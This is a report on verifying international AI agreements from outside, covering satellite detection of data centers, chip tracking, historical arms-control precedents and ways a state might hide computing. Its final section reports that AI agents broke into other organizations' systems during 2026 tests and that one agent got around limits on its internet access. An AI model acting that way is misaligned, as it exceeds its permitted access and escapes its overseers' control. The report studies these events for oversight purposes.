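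The BBC also questioned the counts, pointing out that trees and tall buildings hid parts of some parking lots in the published images, so a different camera angle could change the number of visible cars. Paul Digard, a virologist at the University of Edinburgh, said the study would have been more convincing if it had included cities outside the region for comparison. If hospital traffic had risen as much in a distant city, the increase in Wuhan would have needed another explanation.

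The search data were also weak evidence, because the result depended on which of two near-synonyms the researchers chose. The BBC found that they had used a phrase meaning "symptoms of diarrhea", and that searches for the more common word for diarrhea had fallen in the same period. Combining the search data with the parking data adds little, because searches and parking could both have risen for ordinary reasons.

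Later genetic evidence also makes a large outbreak that summer unlikely. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues compared early samples of the virus and estimated in 2021 that the first human case in Hubei province, where Wuhan is, occurred between mid-October and mid-November 2019.

Ulrich and colleagues had warned the year before that organizations without specialist training could choose the wrong images or process them badly, and that a false conclusion could damage the reputation of anyone who relied on it. But expertise in images would not have been enough in Wuhan, because the study's main weakness was that it lacked a comparison. The researchers could have fixed that by counting cars in other cities.

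### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then expanded its weapons program. Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that made drugs and vaccines, ran much of the work. The program employed tens of thousands of people and had large factories. The plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had fermenters that held 20,000 liters each and used the production of pesticides and other civilian goods as a cover.

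The United States suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, but outside observation didn't establish its nature or size. In April 1979, an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military site there, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

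Insiders provided the decisive evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program. A British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied making weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

Matthew Meselson and colleagues then traveled to Sverdlovsk, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. In 1994, they reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a pattern that contaminated meat could not easily explain. They needed the families' cooperation and old weather records to establish this. Even a very sharp satellite image of the site would not have shown whether the outbreak came from there or from meat.

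### Where AI data centers fit

The nuclear and biological cases suggest that four features make a program easier to observe: large size, equipment that few other buildings have, long construction, and dependence on scarce inputs. The silo fields had the first three to an unusual degree, while a biological program may have none of them.

| | Size | Equipment visible from above | Construction | Scarce input |
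|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo field | More than 100 sites, 3 km apart | Shelters, then hatches | About two years | Missiles and warheads, usually hidden |
| Secret reactor | One or a few buildings | Cooling and power lines, unless disguised | Years | Uranium, which is also radioactive |
| Biological weapons program | Can fit in one laboratory | Air handling, as in civilian laboratories | Can reuse existing buildings | None comparable |
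| AI data center above 100 MW | Large halls, often on a campus | Chillers, generators and substations | Typically 18 to 30 months from concept to operation | Advanced AI chips |

In size and equipment, a large AI data center is much more like a silo field than a biological laboratory. A hall 300 m long and 100 m wide covers about seven times the area of one dome at Yumen. Its cooling equipment is also harder to disguise than a reactor because it needs open air. But a single hall does not form a pattern across an empty desert, as the silos do, and it looks like an ordinary warehouse until the cooling units arrive. Analysts are therefore less likely to notice one data center than 120 silos, even if the data center is easier to see.

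A data center's purpose is much harder to determine than a missile silo's. Silos have almost no civilian use, so an analyst who finds one already knows roughly what it is for. Companies build data centers for many lawful reasons, and a rule might forbid only a particular kind of training. AI is closer to biology in this respect. Analysts can identify the air-handling units at Sergiev Posad-6 without learning what the laboratory is for, just as they can identify a data center's chillers without learning which model its chips are running.

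AI falls somewhere between nuclear and biological activity in how easily it can be monitored, because its inputs are scarce. A few companies design most AI chips, and a large site needs tens of thousands of them, so buyers are easier to trace than someone with a vial of bacteria. But chips emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up, and swabbing a room won't show that they were once there. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China is more than five times its lower estimate, a degree of uncertainty that would be alarming for weapons-grade plutonium.

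All this applies to large sites. A silo has to be big enough for a missile, but the owner of 100 MW of AI hardware can split it among twenty existing buildings of 5 MW each, with some loss of speed and convenience. Those buildings might need no new land or substation, and their cooling would look like that of any other small data center. Chip purchases would then be the main remaining clue.

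## How likely an undeclared AI site is to be found

Outside analysts estimated the power of xAI's Colossus 2 and caught a premature claim at Ajman, but they already knew where both sites were. An undeclared site is one that its owner has not disclosed despite a rule or agreement requiring disclosure, so analysts have to find it before they can measure anything.

### Watching a site and searching a country

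Photographing a known site costs far less than searching a whole country for an undeclared one. The lowest price for sharp images is about $15 per square kilometer. At that price, one image of a 10-square-kilometer campus costs $150, although sellers may set a minimum order. One pass over a country of 500,000 square kilometers would cost $7.5 million, and someone would then have to examine every large building in it.

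Mistakes are also easier to correct when monitoring a known site than when searching for an undeclared one. An analyst who overlooks a new row of chillers at a known campus can still spot it in the next image. But an analyst who searches a country and finds nothing cannot tell whether the country has no hidden site or the search missed it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, separates the problem of checking that known data centers are doing only what their owners have declared from that of checking that nobody has a hidden one. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and would choose the weaker. If inspectors caught 95% of violations at known sites but searchers found only 40% of hidden sites, a cheat would build a hidden site, and the whole system would be only about 40% effective.

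Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of a monitoring system to fail. They add that the search would be easier if governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, because searchers would then only have to find the chips that already existed when an agreement began.

### False alarms

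Undeclared AI sites would probably be much rarer than data centers in general, so false alarms would be an even bigger problem than in an automated search for data centers. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings, five of which are undeclared AI sites. Analysts examine satellite images of every building, and their method flags 90% of the undeclared sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. On average, they will flag 4.5 undeclared sites and about 100 other buildings, so a flagged building has only about a 4% chance of being an undeclared AI site.

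A second source can improve this a lot if its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first. Suppose electricity records show a suspiciously high and steady load at 80% of the real sites and 5% of the other buildings. The analysts can then combine the two sources in different ways:

| Buildings the analysts follow up | Real sites | False leads | Chance that a lead is real |
|---|---|---|---|
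| Flagged in images | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Flagged in both sources | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |
| Flagged in either source | 4.9 | 595 | 0.8% |
| Flagged in both, if the sources share many errors | 3.6 | 52 | 6% |

Following up only the buildings that both sources flag removes nearly all the false leads, but it reduces the share of real sites found from 90% to 72%. Following up every building that either source flags finds 98% of the real sites, but it also produces almost 600 false leads. Which approach is better depends on how hard the next step is. Buying another image of each of 600 buildings is affordable, but no government is likely to let foreign inspectors into 600 factories.

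The last row shows what happens when the same buildings cause false alarms in both sources. A bitcoin mine, for example, may look like an AI site in both the images and the electricity records. If half of the 100 false leads are mines that the electricity records always flag, the second source raises the chance that a lead is real from 4% to only 6%. An analyst who assumed the sources were independent would put that chance at 42%. Records of AI chip sales would help more here than another kind of imagery, because bitcoin miners normally buy different chips.

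### Repeated chances

The longer an undeclared site operates, the more likely it is to be found. Suppose that in any year satellite images have a 30% chance of revealing a particular site, chip records 20%, and insiders 20%, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the site escapes all three in the first year is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448, or about 45%, so the chance that it is found is about 55%. The chance that it escapes for three years is 0.448^3, or about 9%, so the chance that it is found by then is about 91%.

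Three mediocre sources can therefore be quite effective together, given enough time. But an owner can often build a large data center in about two years and might need only a few more months to train a model. The chance of discovery within two years is 80% at these rates. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and also early, before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

Correlation between the sources would lower this estimate too. If the chip records and insiders revealed only sites that the images would also have revealed, the chance of discovery in a year would be 30%, not 55%. Tight security could cause this kind of correlation, since a government that keeps its staff quiet will probably also be careful about its purchases and buildings.

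A site missed one year can also be more likely to be missed the next. Suppose half of all hidden sites have careless owners and a 90% chance of discovery each year, while the other half have careful owners and a 20% chance. The average chance of discovery in the first year is 55%. If every site had that chance each year, 91% would be found within three years. In this example only 74% are, because by then nearly all the undiscovered sites have careful owners.

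This affects how much finding nothing should reassure analysts. An analyst who initially thought there was a 20% chance that a country had one hidden site should lower that to about 2% after three years without a discovery, if the yearly chances of discovery are independent. With the mixture of careless and careful owners, the estimate should fall only to 6%.

All these rates are invented. The method is only as reliable as the rates used, so an agency that multiplied three guesses together could easily get an impressive but nearly meaningless figure.

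### The smallest site a satellite can reveal

Measured detection rates are scarce. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a small sample, since a classifier that could recognize half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

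There is also a physical reason to expect detection to become harder at about this size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW hall may cover just 2,000 square meters. Of American commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a large group of towers next to a small hall is unusual. Smaller sites can use the same equipment as ordinary buildings:

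| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | A large share of all commercial buildings |

There are also more data centers to check at smaller sizes. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (with 70% confidence), and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 500 above 10 MW, but it cites the same study, so it isn't a second estimate. A team with a complete list could check even 1,325 data centers by hand. But Pilz and Heim's estimate probably misses many company-owned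 and Chinese data centers, which are also the hardest for an outsider to list.

The amount of computing that fits under a 10 MW detection limit grows every year. A 10 MW site full of B200s would have about 12,000 H100-equivalents. With the computing per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth building in Omaha, it would have about 51,000. Even if better satellite images lowered the limit, the amount of computing that could escape notice might still rise.

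Even a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is large enough to matter. If it ran at 40% of its peak 8-bit performance, it would take about two years to match the computation xAI used to train Grok 4. A site ten times larger would take about 73 days. The smaller site would by then be well behind the leading developers, but it could still break a rule that set a fixed limit on training computation.

### How many chips could be missing

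Chip records give a separate upper bound on the size of a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the 4.5 million could also be traced, and conclude that the largest possible hidden cluster is on the order of a million H100-equivalents. The reduction from 4.5 million to about a million is their own judgment.

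A million H100-equivalents of B200s would need more than 800 MW. Chip records alone therefore don't rule out a hidden site close to a gigawatt. The building, its power supply and its cooling would be hard to hide, which is a stronger reason to doubt that such a site exists.

Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is the closest thing to such a limit for a single country. Even its lower figure, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would fill two sites of 100,000 each. But smuggled chips need not be in hidden buildings, because a buyer can install them in a publicly known data center.

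Governments with access to companies' records could do better. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposed deal between the United States and China to control AI chips. According to the essay, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the plan, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers, and the governments could trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

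Epoch AI's database, which relies on public information, covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. This is compatible with the 98.5% figure, which is a forecast of what two cooperating governments might find with private records and inspectors. Nobody has tried this yet. If the forecast is right, the missing 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three sites of 100,000 each. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, say that about 99% of the relevant computing is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The 99% and 98.5% figures come from the same plan, so the first doesn't corroborate the second.

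### Insiders, suppliers and inspectors

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs. Governments could use five of them without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which require the country to let inspectors in. The other two depend on new chip features that would report the chips' location or any forbidden use. They accept that every method has gaps and propose combining the methods so that one covers the gaps in another. This works only if the methods have different gaps, which is the same requirement of independence as in the examples above.

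Wasil and colleagues cite precedents showing that such methods have worked elsewhere, but some of these differ greatly from finding a hidden AI site. For energy monitoring, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that officials had exaggerated the growth. That comparison used national totals, but an analyst looking for one building needs much finer data. Wasil and colleagues think energy readings could be converted into a rough estimate of a site's computing, though perhaps only precisely enough to reveal large violations.

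Satellites record little of the heat from a data center, and no published trial shows how often a thermal camera would reveal a hidden site. Infrared imaging has been called particularly promising for finding hidden data centers because their heat is hard to mask, but this is too optimistic as a general claim.

The evidence on whistleblowers comes from much easier conditions than those on a secret government project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three whistleblowers' reports that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money led to a $415 million settlement. They had legal protection and a regulator that wanted their information. Workers on a secret government project might have neither, and the paper warns that a determined government could stop them from contacting anyone. It suggests that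 inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which again requires the government's consent.

Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open sources among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. For finding hidden sites without new technology, they put more weight on national intelligence agencies, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. They also class information from suppliers as supplementary. It could help because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips, and the companies that sell them keep records. Inspections can confirm that a suspicious building is a data center, but some other source has to identify the building first.

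Satellite monitoring can also make leaks more likely. A government that has to hide a building from satellites will probably need more contractors and staff than one that can build in the open, and any of them might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, not counting the people who built the data centers. If each of 287 people independently had a 0.5% chance of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 76%. With a staff of 30, it would be 14%.

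The 0.5% figure is invented, and one employee's loyalty is unlikely to be independent of another's, since a government would choose and watch its staff with this risk in mind. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, and they expect the number of people needed to fall as AI does more of the work. Their ratings draw on published research and 18 expert interviews, but RAND had not yet had the paper formally peer reviewed. Like the list by Wasil and colleagues, the paper carefully assesses which methods ought to work but does not measure how often they do.

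They also have a low opinion of satellite images because they want to detect collections of just thousands of high-end chips. Five thousand H100s would need about 7 MW, based on the power per chip that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 1. That is below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. The Federation of American Scientists bases its guidelines on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it too presents satellite images as one form of verification among several. The two positions are therefore fairly close. Satellite images are a useful first filter for large sites but work poorly for small ones.

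### Whether a gigawatt site could stay secret

Epoch AI holds that nobody can keep a gigawatt site secret. The physical argument is strong because such a site needs a lot of power, releases a lot of heat and takes many people to build. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that larger data centers are more likely to be reported because of "their significance and physical footprint".

The record of past discoveries is weaker evidence that an undeclared site would be found. Companies usually announce their largest sites because they want investors and customers to know about them. No government is known to have tried to hide a gigawatt AI site, so there is no past case to judge from. A database of known sites can't by itself show how many others people have missed.

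Comparing two independent databases could give an estimate of how many sites are missing from both. Ecologists count animals in a similar way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one team lists 60 large data centers in a country, another lists 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all sites, the total would be 75. The two lists together contain 70 sites, so about five are missing from both.

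But if both teams relied on the same news reports, their lists would overlap too much and the estimate of missing sites would be too low. The method also assumes that every site is about equally easy to find, which is least likely to be true of a site someone is hiding.

A better test would be to have one team hide a site and another look for it. Wasil and colleagues propose a form of this exercise on paper. Analysts could also search a region where a referee already had a complete list of large electricity users. The referee would count the sites they found, the false leads, and the months each discovery took. This would replace some of the invented rates with measured ones, but not the rates for sites that a government was hiding.

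Below a gigawatt, secrecy is more plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule it out. They rate satellites as only partly effective at finding an actively hidden site of that size, and ineffective at 10,000. They say that concealment needs more research, so these ratings are mostly judgment. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. It also warns that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly, so a search of the public grid could miss the site. One can therefore share Epoch AI's confidence about gigawatt sites and still seriously doubt that a 100 MW site would be found.

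An owner could also divide the chips among several buildings, which would make each one harder to find but give analysts more chances to find one. Suppose a gigawatt is split among ten sites, each with a 30% chance of discovery in a year. The chance that analysts find at least one is 97%. With 100 sites and a 3% chance each, the chance of finding at least one is still 95%. The owner gains much only if the chance per site falls much faster than the number of sites rises. With 1,000 sites and a 0.1% chance each, for example, the chance of finding at least one drops to 63%.

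These figures again assume independence and count finding one site as success. A 1 MW building might look like an ordinary small data center and reveal nothing about the other 999, unless the same company had bought the chips for all of them. Splitting up the chips also makes training less efficient, although Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training across many smaller sites.

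Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centers are a less likely way to evade an agreement than land sites that are underground or disguised as industrial facilities, but that they still pose some risk.

### The military complex in Beijing

A large military complex in southwest Beijing shows how easily a suspicious site can fit several explanations. The *Financial Times* reported that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it could also hide a huge data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster was giving his personal opinion.

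He argues that a military headquarters would explain heavy security around a data center, that the complex has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling. He also thinks the people running a secret program would prefer one big campus, because splitting training among distant sites would slow it down.

A military headquarters would have guards, land and bunkers whether or not it hid a data center, and Webster thinks the complex probably serves as a protected command center. Its features are evidence of an AI site only to the extent that they are more likely if there is one. If an analyst starts with a 5% probability of a large AI site there and judges these features 1.2 times as likely with such a site as without one, the probability should rise only to about 6%.

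Webster's comparison of sizes is also misleading. He says the complex is far bigger than Meta's planned campus of about 92 acres in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres is about 4 million square feet, which looks like the campus's floor space rather than its land area. Meta reportedly holds about 3,700 acres there, more than twice the area of the Beijing complex. In any case, a large area shows only that a data center would fit.

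Webster says his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex. As he notes, China would try to conceal such a program, but the lack of evidence still makes one less likely. If a large AI site there had a 60% chance of leaving visible signs, finding none should lower the analyst's estimate from 6% to about 2.5%. An analyst who treated guards and digging as signs of an AI program, and missing chillers as signs of concealment, could never discover that the theory was wrong.

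Better evidence would be something that a headquarters doesn't need, such as cooling equipment or power lines for several hundred megawatts, especially if procurement records also showed deliveries of AI chips to the complex. Backup generators and a substation would not be enough, because a command center would also want reliable power.

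## What proposed AI agreements expect of outside observation

Countries that agreed to limit AI would need some way to check on each other. Outside observation is fairly cheap and needs nobody's permission, but it works only for rules about things that outsiders can see. Satellites could do most of the checking for a ban on new gigawatt data centers, but for a ban on a particular kind of training run, they could do little more than show inspectors which buildings to visit.

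### What the arms treaties added to satellites

National technical means are a state's own methods of watching another without its cooperation, such as photographic satellites, radar, and antennas that pick up signals from missile tests. Their limits have long shaped what treaties cover. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed mainly in how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes.

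The 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defenses banned both interference with satellites and deliberate concealment from them. The concealment rule didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices, and a joint commission met to discuss anything that looked suspicious. An AI agreement could copy these terms. A ban on concealment would stop an owner from hiding chillers under a false roof, but an exemption for existing practices would presumably let Amazon keep putting up its standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans.

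Negotiators also had to account for what satellites couldn't see, such as the number of warheads on a missile. Under SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, if either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. An AI agreement could similarly assume that every data center holds the best chips on sale. If those were B200s, one megawatt of IT power would supply about 1,210 H100-equivalents, so a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site would translate to about 83 MW. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. (This is an illustration, not one of the proposals discussed below.) The rule would overcount computing power at sites with older chips, but an owner who objected could invite inspectors in.

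### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Satellites play only a small part in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first published in November 2024. MIRI, a nonprofit, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Scher and Thiergart therefore plan for a well-funded government that has signed an agreement and is determined to cheat. They also assume that political leaders strongly support the agreement.

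Proposals for AI agreements recommend tracking AI chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. A cheating state could spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need only about 6 MW, and a government could afford the split even if it made training 30% more expensive. A search would also turn up many irrelevant buildings, since more than 80% of the power data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Chips are easier to track because they come from fewer than 20 factories.

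Inspectors would first count the chips in declared data centers, then use cameras or devices that report a chip's location to make sure that none left. One such device exchanges signals with servers in known places and measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from somewhere else.

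Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, and even a small gap in the records could matter. Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 8-bit performance, and the owner can account for 95% of the chips' time. In the remaining 5%, the chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations a year, a quarter of the computation xAI used to train Grok 4. No outside estimate of the site's power is precise enough to reveal this.

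Scher and Thiergart consider one promising check to be a limit on how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast connections inside the group but only a slow one to the outside. A link that carries one megabyte a second could deliver about 250,000 words or word fragments each second, which is plenty for answering users. But chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to it. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send over that link. Developers are finding ways to exchange corrections less often, so the limit might need to tighten over time. Inspectors would also need to enter the building to put the limit in place and guard it.

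The main objection to this plan is that it needs access no government has offered and technology that mostly doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the methods they review require years of research. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* still lists distributed training, faster algorithmic progress and the difficulty of classifying what chips are doing as core challenges. The plan also needs a reliable initial count of existing chips, but estimates of how many have been smuggled into China are very uncertain. Outside observers could help find chips missing from that count, and Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data center construction.

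### Checking what states declare

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from four pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover even that work. A verification scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

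In one version of a proposed scheme, a state declares its data centers and installs special hardware in their networks. The hardware calculates short codes, called cryptographic commitments, for all the data that passes through, without revealing the data. The state later supplies the data to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. Computers there recalculate the codes, which match only if the data are genuine, and then test whether the computing followed the rules. The other side learns only the result.

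Harack and colleagues give satellites a supporting role. Satellite images can show the rough scale of a data center, and other intelligence may suggest what hardware it has. A state that leaves a large site out of its declaration therefore risks being caught. But the same chips can do many kinds of computing, so this evidence can't show whether the computing is lawful.

They say that before 1987, states verified every agreement on nuclear weapon controls by unilateral methods. That is broadly true of American and Soviet limits on their own arsenals, although IAEA inspectors were already checking nuclear material in other countries. The naval treaties of the early 20th century also needed no inspectors, because nobody thought a country could hide a fleet under construction.

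Commercial images could serve as evidence in a dispute. A government that detects a violation with a spy satellite may hesitate to publish the image, because doing so would reveal what the satellite can do. Harack and colleagues describe this problem for intelligence in general. Publishing a commercial image of the same site would avoid it.

Their scheme isn't ready to use. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That forecast is optimistic, because nobody has used the special hardware on this scale. The hardware would also monitor only declared data centers, so states would still depend on satellites, chip records and spies to find undeclared ones.

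Perfect detection may not be necessary. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz's 1988 testimony about a missile treaty: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) likewise advises against planning for the worst case. A system that catches most large violations is worth having if small ones bring little advantage. Whether this holds for AI depends partly on how much a cheat could do with a small site.

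### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain one another without a treaty. If one state seemed close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on the training run and, in extreme cases, physically attack the data centers. Fear of sabotage would deter every state from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

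This argument requires more from outside observation than either verification scheme does, because a state can't credibly threaten a physical strike on a data center it can't find. It assumes that such a project needs large facilities that are hard to hide, that rivals would recognize its purpose in time, and that they could set it back without starting a war. The first assumption is reasonable as long as developers train their best models at a few very large sites.

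It is much less plausible that rivals could recognize the project's purpose from outside. Satellite imagery can show where a data center is but not whether there is reason to attack it, because a site training a dangerously powerful model can look just like one that answers questions for the public. Misidentifying a site would waste a day for inspectors but could start a war if a state bombed it.

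The threat of attack could also make data centers harder to observe, because it gives states a reason to bury or scatter them. An honest state that has signed a treaty, by contrast, has a reason to keep its data centers visible. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also favor some transparency and inspections, so that states don't sabotage harmless projects by mistake. But rivals would then have to agree on access, which is also the hardest part of the treaty proposals.

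### Which IAEA tools carry over to AI

Krawec looks for methods that could work sooner. In her paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), she reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programs. For each one, she considers how technically difficult an AI version would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. She discusses three in detail:

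| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's rating | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, papers, patents and chip shipments | High feasibility | None |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish more about their computing, incidents and audits | Medium feasibility | AI companies |
| List of nuclear material at a site | List of all hardware in a data center | Low feasibility | Governments, which would have to create a body that can demand the list |

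Open-source analysis carries over well to AI because it doesn't depend on measuring radiation or entering buildings. With enough funding, independent researchers could set up the database themselves. Krawec expects its coverage to be incomplete, and she leaves the use of optical, radar and thermal images of data centers to future research.

Her ratings reflect how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. A verified hardware list has the lowest rating of the three but would be by far the most informative, since it would remove the guesswork about chips that makes estimates of computing capacity so uncertain. The IAEA also gets more from open sources than an AI database would at first, because its analysts can compare them with countries' declarations. AI developers publish "system cards" about their models' abilities and risks, but they have no general duty to declare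 their data centers to an international body.

### What no outside image shows

An image of a data center does not show who is using the chips. When Anthropic agreed to use all of xAI's Colossus, an analyst who assumed that the builder was also the user would have credited the site's power to the wrong company. Anthropic announced that agreement, but when a contract is secret, analysts may have only leaks and hints in financial filings.

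An image also does not show whether the chips are training a model or serving one to users. Very fast power readings might help, but Harack and colleagues note that it is hard to classify computing jobs reliably even with detailed data on hardware use, and even if nobody is hiding anything. The distinction is becoming less clear because of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and then adjusts it according to the results. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is very similar to answering users' requests.

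Images reveal even less about which model is running. A model is a set of files, and an operator can replace one with another on the same chips without moving any equipment. A rule that allowed one model and banned its successor therefore could not rely on images at all.

Safeguards are mostly software too. They determine whether an AI agent can reach the internet, whether a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and whether anyone reviews what the agent does. Two identical buildings could run the same model and draw the same power, one with careful controls and the other with none. Outsiders can test the safeguards of a public product, but not those of a model that a company uses only internally.

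### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses in the late summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. No treaty required the pauses, but they are a useful case for studying what an outside observer could have verified.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) training aimed at deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks.

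In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

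| Announced step | What an outsider could check | What outsiders had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause of RL training | Whether known sites were still running | Which jobs had stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI's delay of its largest RL run | Almost nothing, since the run had not begun | That OpenAI did not start it early or under another name |
| Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations | Any outside firm involved could confirm that its own work had stopped | Whether similar tests continued internally |
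| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk RL environments | Almost nothing | Which environments it counted as higher-risk, and whether they were off |
| OpenAI's wider pause in September | Customers could test the products open to them | Training, evaluation and tool use inside the company |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model went on sale | Whether staff or agents still used it internally |

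The strongest outside evidence concerns public products, and collecting it requires only an account with the company. Satellite images contribute very little. OpenAI's site in Abilene has an estimated 824 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's usual range for average consumption, 60 to 80% of capacity, spans about 165 MW there. An observer who didn't already know the site's normal load couldn't recognize a drop smaller than that as a pause. A pause might not lower the load at all, because OpenAI could use the chips to serve customers or run permitted experiments. If the load did fall, maintenance could also explain it.

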